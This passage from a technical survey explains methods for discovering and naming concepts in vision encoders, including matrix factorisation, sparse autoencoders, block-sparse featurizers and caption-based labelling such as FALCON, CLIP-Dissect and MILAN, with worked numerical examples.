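Sometimes the crops for a concept have no obvious theme. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the last layers, which merge everything that counts towards the same class. To split an unclear concept into sub-concepts, they take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorise again at an earlier layer. For a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and solves only for the amount of each concept.

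Both methods require non-negative activations. A ResNet-50 meets this requirement because its layers end by setting negative values to zero, but the final vectors of CLIP and most vision transformers contain negative numbers. The user also has to choose the number of concepts, which partly replaces FALCON's threshold.

### Singular vectors

Singular value decomposition (SVD) works with negative numbers. It finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the data each accounts for. For the table of morels and corals, the first two directions are about (0.80, 0.26, 0.54) and (0.17, 0.78, −0.61). They rebuild the table exactly, as the two concept vectors do, but are harder to name because the first mixes morels and corals and the second contrasts them. No perpendicular pair could match the true concepts, because both concepts use feature 1 and their cosine is 0.5.

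Opposed meanings also show up in real encoders. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) computes singular vectors from CLIP's weights and lists phrases that match each end of a vector. One vector has rooms in a house at one end and outdoor locations at the other.

Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, use clustering to separate directions that mix concepts. They start with the singular vectors of one layer's activations. For each class, they multiply activations by gradients to estimate how much each singular vector affects the class score, then rank the vectors by how far this effect exceeds the effect for other classes. They then cluster the images with the highest values along a chosen vector. The average activations of each cluster become a concept vector, so the final vectors need not be perpendicular.

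In Inception-V3, the top singular vector for "police van" responded to parts of vans and to the chests of dogs. Clustering split it into one vector for police logo graphics and one for dog fur. Another singular vector was split into vectors for babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Most singular vectors needed no splitting, but many single features did. These counts depend on a distance threshold that sets how fine the clusters are.

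People could recognise the concepts. Thirty participants saw sets of five masked images, four from one concept and one from another, and picked the odd one out 88% of the time. To test whether the network used the concepts, Graziani and colleagues set the weights linked to each class's top five concepts to zero. Accuracy on held-out images fell from 76.2% to 67.6%, but only to 73.4% when they removed random weights.

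### Concepts with several dimensions

A single direction can only represent how much of something is present. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a linear subspace, which may have any number of dimensions. To find these subspaces, MCD takes activation vectors from many image locations and writes each one as a combination of as few of the others as possible. Vectors that appear in each other's combinations probably belong to the same subspace.

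Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2). The third is the sum of the first two, so these three lie in a plane, even though the first two are perpendicular and, by distance or cosine, no more alike than the first and the fourth. The last two are multiples of each other, so they lie on a line. MCD applies spectral clustering to these linear relationships, then runs PCA within each cluster to get directions that span its subspace.

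MCD can then split a new activation vector into one part per subspace plus a remainder. If only linear operations follow the layer, the contributions of these parts add up exactly to the class score (apart from a constant). A completeness score η measures how much of the class's weight vector w lies within the subspaces:

η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖²

where w⊥ is the part outside them. If w is (2, 2, 1) and the concepts span only the first two coordinates, η is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89.

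On a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach an η of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7 single directions. But the MCD concepts had about 44 dimensions each, or roughly 210 in total. The MCD explanation is shorter because each large subspace counts as one item, and a short label may not be enough to describe one. For police vans, the five concepts could be windows and livery, livery again, blue lights, buildings and tyres. When Vielhaben and colleagues forced the subspaces to be perpendicular, they got one broad concept and several that were hardly active, and the method no longer separated a dog's head from its fur.

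The number of concepts needed also depends on how the model was trained. Five concepts gave an η of 0.89 on the original ResNet-50, but only 0.49 on the same architecture trained with a newer recipe.

Puścian (2026), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*, applied MCD to SigLIP, an image and text model similar to CLIP, with mixed results. In one photograph, three of the six concepts separately covered a dog, the ground and a ball, while in another no concept specialised in any animal. Puścian lists the lack of names for the concepts as an open problem.

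### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also writes activations as sums of directions, but it usually learns far more directions than the encoder has features and uses only a few for each image. For an activation vector h, it computes

z = σ(hE + c)

ĥ = zD

E and D are learned weight matrices, and c is a learned offset vector. The entries of z are the latents, and row i of D is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the error ‖h − ĥ‖². In the notation of matrix factorisation, D corresponds to W and each code z to a row of U.

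The function σ switches most latents off, and the main variants differ in how it does this. Suppose the raw scores hE + c are 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3:

- A vanilla SAE sets negative scores to zero, giving 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. An extra penalty on the sum of the latents pushes small values towards zero during training.
- A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of scores. With k = 2, it gives 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0.
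- A JumpReLU SAE keeps scores above a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it gives 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.

An SAE has separate weights for reading a concept (E) and writing it (D). *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) explains why one direction may not work for both. Suppose an encoder represents "dog" by adding α × (1, 0), while an unrelated property of the picture adds β × (1, 1). The activation vector is then (α + β, β). Its dot product with the writing direction for "dog", (1, 0), is α + β, so the other property distorts the result. Its dot product with the reading direction, (1, −1), is exactly α. The reading direction should therefore be used to select the highly activating images for a label, while the activation should be changed along the writing direction to test the concept's effect on a prediction.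 Doumanoglou and colleagues learn such pairs without a reconstruction target, then name them using *Network Dissection*.

SAEs work on current encoders. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) trained all three variants on the outputs of six encoders, including SigLIP and DINOv3, a recent successor to DINO. They tested the latents on collages of four small pictures. For two collages with different pictures, they swapped the latents for those pictures between the two vectors. This should leave the similarity between the vectors the same, and the median change was within 10%, with TopK the most accurate. The test is lenient, because a swap that had no effect would also pass. More convincingly, removing the latents for shared pictures from one vector lowered the cosine similarity in 91–95% of pairs. However,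 the collages contained only ten distinct pictures, one per category, so the latents didn't have to recognise varied examples of anything. The explanations show each latent as a few image crops, without words.

### Feature splitting

Roberts and colleagues note that an SAE with more latents learns narrower concepts. A single latent for dogs might become several for breeds or poses in a larger SAE. Because of this feature splitting, a list of labels may contain many near-duplicates, none of which covers the whole concept.

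*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces much of it to the assumption that a concept is a single direction. The orientation of a curve is a simple counterexample. Each orientation θ can be described exactly by two coordinates, (cos θ, sin θ), which place it on a circle. But an SAE has a limited number of active latents and may do better to use only one for the curve. If that latent's direction is off by an angle δ, the squared error is sin² δ. With four latents evenly spaced around the circle, the largest possible error is 45°, which loses 50% of the squared length. Eight latents reduce the worst loss to 15%, and sixteen to 4%. So training favours many latents that each cover a narrow range of orientations.

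Iterated grouping is meant to merge split latents afterwards. One SAE for CLIP has 81,920 latents for 1,280 features. About a quarter of the latents never switch on, and an average image activates about 60, including several that concern the same subject. For each image, iterated grouping scales the directions of the active latents to length 1 and clusters them with k-means, giving more weight to more active latents. It uses the largest number of clusters for which every cluster has at least a minimum amount of activation.

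For example, a photograph of a cat might activate latents for fur (6), whiskers (5), grass (4), lawns (3) and haze (2), and each cluster might need a total activation of at least 4. Three clusters would leave haze alone with only 2. With two clusters, fur and whiskers total 11 and the rest total 9, so the method stops there, with haze grouped with grass and lawns. A faint but distinct element can therefore be lost in a larger group. Each grouping applies to only one image, so the same latent may be grouped with different latents in another. An image generator that accepts CLIP vectors can turn a group into a picture, which people often find easy to recognise but hard to describe.

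This method would not group all the latents for curve orientation, because it clusters by direction and latents for opposite orientations point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. FALCON's approach of grouping features that are highly active together would not join them either, because they are never active on the same curve.

### Learning directions in blocks

Block-sparse featurizers, which Fel and colleagues introduced in June 2026, group the directions before training starts. They divide the code into G blocks of b numbers each, and every block has its own b directions:

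ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

A block's strength is the length of its code, ‖z_g‖. The featurizer keeps the k strongest blocks in full and sets the others to zero. Suppose one block has the code (3, 4) and another has (−4.5, 0). Their strengths are 5 and 4.5, so with k = 1 the featurizer keeps both numbers in the first block and sets the second block to zero. A method that kept the two numbers with the largest absolute values would instead keep −4.5 and 4, and lose the 3. The numbers in a code can be negative, because otherwise a block could represent only part of its subspace.

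Fel and colleagues built three versions. The vanilla version learns its reading and writing weights separately. The Grassmannian version keeps the directions within a block perpendicular and of length 1, and uses them for both reading and writing. The Group Lasso version subtracts a threshold from every block's strength instead of keeping a fixed number of blocks. With a threshold of 2, the code (3, 4) drops in strength from 5 to 3 and becomes (1.8, 2.4), while any block with a strength below 2 switches off.

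They first tested recovery on synthetic data, where the right answer is known. They placed 128 concepts in a 128-dimensional space. Half were single directions, and the rest were shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each data point was the sum of four concepts. For each concept, they found the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the concept's variance that block reconstructed. The block-sparse versions recovered 0.93 to 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99. A TopK SAE recovered about 0.53, even though it could use as many latents per concept as the concept had dimensions.

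This shows that blocks work when the data have the structure that blocks assume. Another method in the test, which assigns each data point to one subspace rather than to a sum of several, had a recovery of only 0.38. Recovery rose to 0.88 when Fel and colleagues reused its subspaces but let each point be a sum of several. MCD may have a similar weakness, because its clustering step puts each activation vector in a single subspace.

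### The cost of naming active units

With real encoders there is no known answer, and larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore ask how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. Part of the cost is naming the active units. Picking one of four blocks takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and picking k of G takes

log₂ (G choose k)

Naming 10 of 1,000 blocks takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same directions has 3,000 latents, and naming the 30 that correspond to those ten blocks takes about 239 bits. Naming blocks takes fewer bits because each block's three directions share one name.

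An SAE does not have to use 30 latents, though. If it approximates each concept with one latent, naming 10 of 3,000 takes only about 94 bits, but the approximation leaves a larger error. A fair comparison must therefore count the bits needed to correct the error, as well as those for the coordinates and the directions themselves. Fel and colleagues added these up for DINOv3, at an accuracy that hardly affects classification. The Grassmannian version needed fewer bits than single directions at every setting they tried, and did best with two to four dimensions per block. The vanilla version did best with one to three. Because the vanilla version with one dimension per block is simply an SAE, the advantage of blocks is less certain for that version.

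A block can use fewer dimensions than it has. Fel and colleagues measured this mainly by the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's code divided by the variance along its strongest direction. For DINOv3, the average settled between two and four, even in blocks with 16 dimensions. This range reasonably describes the main variation in a typical block but not all of it, because the stable rank gives little weight to weak directions. For example, a block with a variance of 6 along one direction and 0.8 along each of 15 others has a stable rank of 18/6 = 3, although it uses all 16 directions. By another measure, the effective rank, the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about 10 of their 16 dimensions.

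### Curves and lighting

The image classifier InceptionV1 has a family of features that detect curves, each in a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents fill most of the gaps between those ranges, but each latent also covers only a narrow range. Fel and colleagues found one block that stays active at every orientation, and its code moves along a closed loop as the curve rotates. The original curve detectors respond to different parts of this loop.

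The loop is more complicated than a circle. About 59% of its variation repeats once per full turn, 18% every 180° and 12% every 120°. To check that the faster repetitions weren't noise, Fel and colleagues gave the same block an artificial input containing only the once-per-turn pattern and random noise. Each faster repetition then accounted for only 0.04% of the variation. The 180° pattern explains why some curve detectors respond equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down.

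Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun. One block in DINOv3 tracked the amount of sunlight on the object, and another tracked the amount of shadow, whether the object was a rabbit or a teapot. A label based on the objects in the top images would not have described what these blocks respond to.

### What a label for a block must cover

Another DINOv3 block covers a gradual range from leafy heads of cabbage to cauliflower florets. The block's strength indicates whether an image patch contains this kind of vegetable, and the direction of its code indicates where the patch lies on that range.

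Suppose the codes for a leaf and a floret are (3, 0) and (0, 3). Both have a strength of 3, so they rank equally by strength, and the top images will include some of each. "Cabbage" would be wrong for the florets. "Vegetable" would fit all the images, but it would also fit carrots and wouldn't distinguish leaves from florets. An accurate description needs a word for the whole block and more words for places within it.

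Labelling the coordinates one at a time doesn't solve this, because individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. Rotating a block's directions and its codes together changes the coordinates but leaves the reconstruction the same. Fel and colleagues instead run PCA on everything the block adds to the reconstructions, then colour each patch of an image by its position along the three main directions. The colours show a viewer that leaf and floret differ, but the viewer still has to look at the pictures and find words for them, because the block contains only directions and numbers.

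## From example images to concept words

FALCON takes its words from existing captions of other images. It finds the captions that best fit the images on which a feature or group activates strongly, then scores the words that recur in them. This requires no annotations or new training, but the scoring biases the labels in several ways. Methods that use word lists, trained captioners or multimodal language models avoid some of these biases but introduce others.

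### Cropping the images and finding captions

The komondor feature, feature 10 of a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, is a simple case. For each highly activating image, FALCON draws a Grad-CAM heatmap for the feature and crops the image to the region where the heatmap is strong. In a ResNet, each final feature is the average of one channel's activation map. If Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, all other channels get zero weight and the heatmap is that channel's activation map. This map is usually a 7 × 7 grid, with each cell corresponding to 32 × 32 pixels, so the crop follows an object's outline only roughly.

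FALCON intersects the heatmaps of the features in a group. If one heatmap covers 12 cells and another covers 10, and 4 of those cells coincide, the crop shows only those 4. This works well for two features that both respond to the texture of a morel, but less well if one responds to a dog's head and the other to its legs, because the two regions may barely overlap. Adding more features can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it, and Kalibhat and colleagues do not say what FALCON does when no overlap remains.

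CLIP then turns each crop into a vector, which is compared by cosine similarity with the caption vectors of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Fifty crops require about 20 billion comparisons, but the caption vectors are the same for every feature, and LAION provides them precomputed. FALCON keeps the five closest captions for each crop.

### The Word Score

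From these captions FALCON extracts nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases. It drops stop words such as "the", words that contain digits or special characters, and words such as "photo" and "background" that do not name a concept. Each remaining word w gets a score:

Word Score(w) = (1/n) Σ_q max_p C_w(q, p)

Here n is the number of highly activating images. C_w(q, p) is the cosine similarity between image q and its p-th caption if that caption contains w, and 0 otherwise. So for each image, FALCON takes the highest similarity among the captions that contain the word, then averages these values over all images.

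Suppose a feature has three highly activating images, and the word is "shaggy":

| Image | Cosines of captions with "shaggy" | Best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.32, 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | none | 0 |

The score is (0.32 + 0.31 + 0) / 3 = 0.21. FALCON keeps words that score above 0.08.

For the komondor feature, Kalibhat and colleagues report these scores:

| Word | Word Score | In the final label |
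| --- | --- | --- |
| white | 0.37 | no |
| dog | 0.30 | no |
| shaggy | 0.29 | yes |
| coat | 0.26 | yes |
| komondor | 0.20 | yes |
| corded | 0.16 | yes |

A later step removes "white" and "dog", because those words also fit comparison images on which the feature is low.

The five closest captions out of 400 million probably have similar cosines, so the score mostly depends on how many images have a caption with the word. If every caption here had a cosine of about 0.37, "white" would appear in captions for every image, "komondor" for just over half of them and "corded" for about 43%. The breed name is the most precise word on the list, but it scores lower than "dog" and "coat".

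### What the score favours

Every word in a caption gets the cosine of the whole caption. If image 1 had the caption "shaggy dog on a lawn", "lawn" would also get 0.32 for that image. With only three images, its average score would be 0.11, enough to pass the threshold. With 11 images, the minimum for a FALCON group, it would be 0.03. At a cosine of 0.32, a word must appear in the captions of at least 3 of the 11 images to pass. Averaging therefore removes most words that appear by accident, but it keeps words for a background that a quarter of the images share.

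Synonyms split a concept's score between them. If half the images have captions with "sofa" and the other half have captions with "couch", each word scores about 0.16, although every image shows the same thing. Five synonyms spread evenly over the images would score 0.064 each, and all five would fail. In practice the effect is usually smaller, because each image has five captions, which may use different synonyms.

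The score favours common words because it doesn't correct for how often a word appears in captions generally. "White" and "head" are among the five most frequent words for all six ResNet-50 encoders whose groups Kalibhat and colleagues labelled. They point out that such attributes are frequent in ImageNet, which is surely part of the reason, but the score would favour these words anyway.

A poor crop gives the background a good score. FALCON can only label a feature with words that occur in the captions, so it cannot label a texture that nobody wrote about.

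The threshold seems well placed. When people judged FALCON's words in a study, the words that everyone found relevant had an average CLIP score of 0.284, compared with 0.067 for those that nobody found relevant.

### Correcting for common words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) starts from a list of words instead of captions. The default list is the 20,000 most common English words. The method records a feature's activation on each image in an unlabelled probe set, and uses CLIP to compute how similar each image is to each word. It then labels the feature with the word whose similarities across the images best match the feature's activations.

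How to measure the match matters a great deal. The cosine between the two patterns did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the feature. A better measure is weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI):

WPMI(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

B is the set of images that activate the feature most, and p(t | B) is the product of the probabilities p(t | x) that word t suits each image x in B. The second term lowers the scores of words that suit many images, and λ sets by how much. Suppose B has two images, and for each, the probability is 0.5 for "dog" and 0.4 for "komondor". The products are 0.25 and 0.16, so "dog" ranks higher before the second term is applied. If the overall probabilities are 0.1 for "dog" and 0.01 for "komondor" and λ is 1, the scores become log 2.5 and log 16, so "komondor" ranks higher.

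Oikarinen and Weng got the best results from a soft version, SoftWPMI, in which each image belongs to B with a probability m between 0 and 1. Each image contributes a factor of 1 + m(p(t | x) − 1) to the product. An image with m = 0 has no effect, one with m = 1 contributes its full p(t | x), and one with m = 0.5 and p(t | x) = 0.4 contributes 0.7. In an evaluation of 500 randomly chosen neurons, the label was a good match for 65.5% on average.

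*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which applies the same correction to whole phrases. Its training data cover about 20,000 features from seven networks. For each feature, three people looked at 15 image regions that activated it strongly and described what the regions had in common. MILAN trains two models on these descriptions. A captioner estimates how likely a person would be to describe a set of regions with a given phrase, and a language model estimates how likely the phrase is regardless of the feature. To name a new feature, MILAN generates 50 phrases with the captioner and ranks them by WPMI.

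MILAN's output can be as specific as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which no list of single words contains. MILAN subtracts only a fraction of the term (λ = 0.2), because subtracting all of it penalises words like "the" and produces broken English. For a ResNet that was trained on ImageNet and left out of MILAN's training data, the correction raised agreement with human descriptions from 0.27 to 0.35 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are. For one trained to recognise places, agreement rose only from 0.30 to 0.31.

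The preference for common words persists in current models. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) use a linear function to approximate how a vision-language model answers a question such as which word best describes an object's colour. The function's constant term, which does not depend on the image, made "gray" about 49 times as likely as "silver". Setting it to zero removed this preference but allowed words of the wrong kind, such as "taxi" instead of "yellow". They therefore use the constant term only to shortlist 200 plausible answers, then choose among them based on the image alone.

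### Pooling synonyms

Comparing images directly with words eases the synonym problem, because every picture of a sofa raises the score of "sofa", whatever its caption says. But near-duplicate words then fill the top of the ranking. In *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024) combine these words into a common description. They start with unnamed CAVs that an algorithm has discovered. For each CAV, they collect the 100 images or crops that match it best, measuring the match by the dot product of the CAV with the activations at a location in the image. SoftWPMI then ranks 20,000 words. They average the CLIP vectors of the best words, giving more weight to higher scores, and take the word nearest to the average as the common description.

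To check this, they made CAVs for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, so that the right names were known. Five of the results:

| Class | Five best words, in order | Common description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | puppy, dog, canine, pundit, dug | dog |
| Deer | grazing, gnu, deer, female, wildlife | deer |
| Horse | equine, horseback, horse, horses, equestrian | horse |
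| Airplane | aircraft, aviation, plane, airplanes, planes | aircraft |
| Frog | mating, meal, head, emerging, frog | mating |

For dogs, deer and horses, the class name was closest to the average of the leading words, though it was not the best single word. Related words such as "horse", "horses" and "equine" shift this average in the same direction, whereas in FALCON they would compete with each other. Averaging can't help when the leading words are wrong, as with the frog. The same method described the CAV for the handwritten digit 1 as "makefile", a programming term.

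### How much of the image to show

Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared whole images with receptive fields, the part of an image that can influence one location in a layer. For one CAV from an early layer of a ResNet-50, whole images gave the word "underwater" and receptive fields gave "blue". For another, the words were "insects" and "verde", which is Spanish for green. The colours are more believable, since each location in an early layer depends on a patch too small to contain a whole underwater scene.

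Marking the right region doesn't guarantee that a captioner will describe it. One recurring failure of MILAN is describing what surrounds the highlighted regions instead of the regions themselves.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error in two recent vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' vision encoders and had the models name the latents. In the standard procedure, the model received the five images that activated a latent most, either with the patches where the latent was inactive masked or with a heatmap over the full image. The alternative, steering, needs no example images. They gave the model a blank white image, added the latent's direction to the encoder's activations, and asked the model what the image showed.

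When labeling latents from example images, the model often named an animal where the steering label described the background. One latent was labeled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from its images, while steering produced a description of thin branches with dark berries. InternVL3 did this for 41.7% of latents with heatmaps but only 6.3% with masks, among the 300 latents on which the two procedures differed most in a test of how well the label located the active region. The rates are probably lower for ordinary latents, because these 300 were chosen for disagreement and the steering label was used to define the background.

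This seems to favour tight crops, but hiding the surroundings can also make labels worse. Ferrando and colleagues generated pictures from the labels and compared the latent's activation on them with its activation on random photographs. For Gemma 3, the chance that the generated picture activated the latent more was 79% for labels made with heatmaps and 72% for labels made with masks. Steering alone reached 68%, and combining it with heatmap images did best, at 84%. So context can mislead the model, but it can also help it recognise what it is looking at. FALCON's rectangular crop is a compromise that keeps some of the context, but Kalibhat and colleagues do not report how the crop's size affects the labels.

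### Words from outside a list

The vocabulary can limit a method more than the matching does. Oikarinen and Weng showed this on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, whose correct labels are the class names. They kept the probe images fixed and varied the list of words:

| Word list | Similarity of label to class name |
| --- | --- |
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
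| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

The method almost always finds the right names when they are on the list, but even a 20,000-word list gets only a middling score if it lacks them. The score also depends on the probe images. With small CIFAR-100 photographs instead of ImageNet's, the longest common-word list scored 0.37. For a hidden feature, nobody knows which names should be on the list. Retrieving captions has an advantage here, because FALCON's captions contain far more words than any of these lists, including breed names such as "komondor".

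Methods that use generative models don't need a preset list of concept words. Describe-and-Dissect, the method in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), adds crops to the probe images, uses one model to caption the images that activate a neuron most, and uses GPT to summarise the captions into a few candidate labels. It then generates images for each candidate and selects the label whose images activate the neuron best. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a more open-ended system, MAIA, in which a language model can look at the top images, generate new ones and edit existing ones before choosing a description.

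NeurFlow applies this approach to groups. Cao and colleagues pool the patches that led a set of neurons to be grouped together and ask GPT-4o to describe the visual features that the patches share. Each neuron contributes only its relevant patches, so its other meanings don't affect the label. GPT-4o then matches the description with those of groups in the preceding layer, so that the labels also explain how simple features combine into complex ones. Cao and colleagues demonstrate the labelling on the class "great white shark" and judge the results by eye, so they don't measure how often GPT-4o mislabels a group.

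*Through the LENS* (2026) labels groups in vision-language models, where text and images pass through the same layers. Each group is a component of a mixture model and covers one local region of the representation space. Some components collect both image patches and pieces of text, so a second vision-language model, the judge, receives cropped patches and text passages together, ordered by how strongly they belong to the component. The judge then writes one short description of the component.

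### A label for each meaning

MILAN's description of one neuron covered dog faces but missed the cupcakes that the neuron also responded to. The Word Score might catch such a second meaning. If half of a feature's images showed rockets and half showed morels, "rocket" and "mushroom" could each score about 0.16, and both would pass. But the label would be a single list that doesn't show which words belong together.

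SIEVE, the method in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), clusters a neuron's example images before choosing words for them. It takes the 20 images that activate the neuron most, crops them to the active region and groups the crops by appearance. For each cluster, it picks from a list the two words or phrases with the highest average CLIP similarity to the crops. It then generates pictures from each phrase and counts how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. For one ResNet-18 neuron, SIEVE picked "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Of the pictures generated from the first phrase, 98% passed this test, compared with only 26% for the second, so SIEVE rejects the second phrase.

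On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels activated their neurons on 86% of generated pictures, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 46% each for FALCON and MILAN. The comparison favors SIEVE, which leaves out neurons without a clear preference and discards labels that score below average on this same measure before computing the final figure. Without the label filter, SIEVE scored 73%, well ahead of the others but still only on the easier neurons. Removing only the clustering lowered the score from 86% to 82%, so naming each meaning separately accounts for a small part of the gain.

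Another option is to split the feature itself, as Hesse and colleagues did with the channels of convolutional networks. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, cluster a neuron's strongest activations by which units in the preceding layer caused them, and build one subunit per cluster. Suppose a neuron adds up three earlier units with weights (1, 1, 0.5). On a dog, those units have the values (4, 0, 1), and on a violin (0, 4, 1). The neuron's activation is 4.5 in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. DUNE would give the first weight to one subunit and the second to another, and share the third equally:

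| | Weights | Dog | Violin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subunit 1 | (1, 0, 0.25) | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| Subunit 2 | (0, 1, 0.25) | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Sum | (1, 1, 0.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The subunits always add up to the original neuron, so the network's output does not change, whereas a sparse autoencoder leaves some reconstruction error. DUNE needs no labelled images and works on transformers, including DINOv2, the encoder between DINO and DINOv3. It doesn't produce words, but each subunit has its own top images, and any of the naming methods could start from those.

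A single label can also cover several meanings and show how they combine. *Beyond Top Activations* describes explanations such as "cat OR dog" and weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", where the weights show how strongly a neuron responds to each concept. For language models, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature several descriptions and a score for how different they are.

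These methods name every cluster of a single feature, whereas FALCON adds a second feature until only one meaning remains and labels that meaning. Naming every cluster describes more of what the feature does, including meanings that never occur alongside another strongly active feature.

### Retrieved captions and generated captions

FALCON could also have a model write new captions for its crops. Kalibhat and colleagues tried this with BLIP-2, a captioning model from 2023, and had people choose the better explanation for 91 features. The participants preferred the labels from retrieved captions 58.12% of the time and the BLIP-2 labels 41.8% of the time.

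That lead is modest, and Kalibhat and colleagues do not say how many people voted on each feature. If each feature got one vote, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven even if neither kind of label were better. More votes per feature would make the result firmer. They also used a version of BLIP-2 tuned on COCO, a set of photographs with plain captions about the overall scene. Such captions are more likely to mention a white dog on grass than a komondor's corded coat. The comparison therefore supports retrieval over one early captioner with a limited style, but provides little evidence about captioners in general.

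Current models write much fuller captions. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Pro describe images in several sentences, covering colours, textures, lighting and spatial relations. To check the captions, they generated new images from the text alone and compared them with the originals using DINOv3. Matching pairs were much more similar than random pairs.

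Lad and colleagues used image captions to label computer models of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. For each modeled neuron, Gemini received the captions of the 15 images that activated it most and the 15 that activated it least, and wrote a short description. Pictures generated from these descriptions drove 96.1% of the modeled neurons in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Random photographs did so for about 10%. A current captioner would therefore probably do better than BLIP-2 at naming features in vision encoders as well. However, Lad and colleagues tested whether the words reproduced the activation, while Kalibhat and colleagues asked which words people preferred.

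Even when a captioner writes well, retrieval has the advantage of letting its user control the vocabulary, since the captions can be replaced or extended without retraining anything. For an encoder trained on chest X-rays, Kalibhat and colleagues suggest taking the text from radiology reports and replacing CLIP with a model trained on medical images.

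## Removing words with comparison images

A word can score highly because it describes something common to the example images, even if the feature does not respond to it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the feature's top images contain cats, and a method that looks only at those images may label the feature "cat". A photograph of a cat without a carton can help correct this. If the feature's activation is low on that photograph, a cat alone is not enough to activate it. Better captions would not fix the label, because "cat" correctly describes many of the top images.

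### Images on which the target feature is low

FALCON searches the probe images for such counterexamples. For feature i, it takes the vectors of the highly activating images, leaves out coordinate i and averages the rest. Call this average h_μ, and let h_j,V be the vector of image j without coordinate i. Image j becomes a comparison image if

h_ji < ε and h_j,V · h_μ ≥ β

Here ε is the feature's mean over all probe images, and Kalibhat and colleagues set β to 0.7. The first condition requires the target feature to be low, and the second requires the other features to resemble those of the average highly activating image.

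Suppose an encoder has four features, for corded coats, dogs, whiteness and grass, and the target is the first. Two komondor photographs have the vectors (0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.1), so h_μ is (0.6, 0.6, 0.1). Let ε be 0.2:

| Image | Vector | h_j,V · h_μ | Comparison image? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samoyed (a fluffy white dog) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.85 | yes |
| Black Labrador on a lawn | (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.55 | no, too different |
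| First komondor | (0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.73 | no, target too high |

FALCON captions the comparison images as before, but without cropping them, and discards every word it extracts from these captions. This step removed "white" and "dog" from the komondor label, although they had the two highest Word Scores. For another feature of the same encoder, the comparison images show vans and similar vehicles, and the remaining words are "ambulance" and "side".

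Each word is either kept or removed. Kalibhat and colleagues give no separate cutoff for the comparison images, so the usual 0.08 presumably applies. In that case, a word that scores 0.30 on the highly activating images and 0.09 on the comparison images is removed, even though it fits the first set much better.

### When no image qualifies

The 0.7 threshold can be impossible to reach. Every full vector has length 1, so h_j,V has a length of at most 1. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

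h_j,V · h_μ ≤ ‖h_j,V‖ ‖h_μ‖ ≤ ‖h_μ‖

If h_μ is shorter than 0.7, no image in any collection can pass, and FALCON has no words to remove.

An average is short when the vectors in it point in different directions. Suppose a feature is high on equal numbers of rocket and morel images, and the rocket vectors are at right angles to the morel vectors once that feature is removed. Even if all the rocket vectors were identical, and all the morel vectors were too, the average would be only about 0.71 times as long as the vectors in it. At SimCLR's activation threshold of 0.34, those vectors have a length of at most √(1 − 0.34²) = 0.94 without the target feature, so h_μ can't be longer than 0.66. The filter therefore does nothing for some features with very diverse images. It also does little when h_μ is slightly longer, because at a length of 0.75, an image would need a cosine of at least 0.93 with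 h_μ.

For a group, FALCON requires every feature in the group to be low on a comparison image, and all the remaining features to resemble the average. This tightens the limit. Leaving out k features that each exceed α removes more than kα² from the squared length of each vector, so

‖h_μ‖² < 1 − kα²

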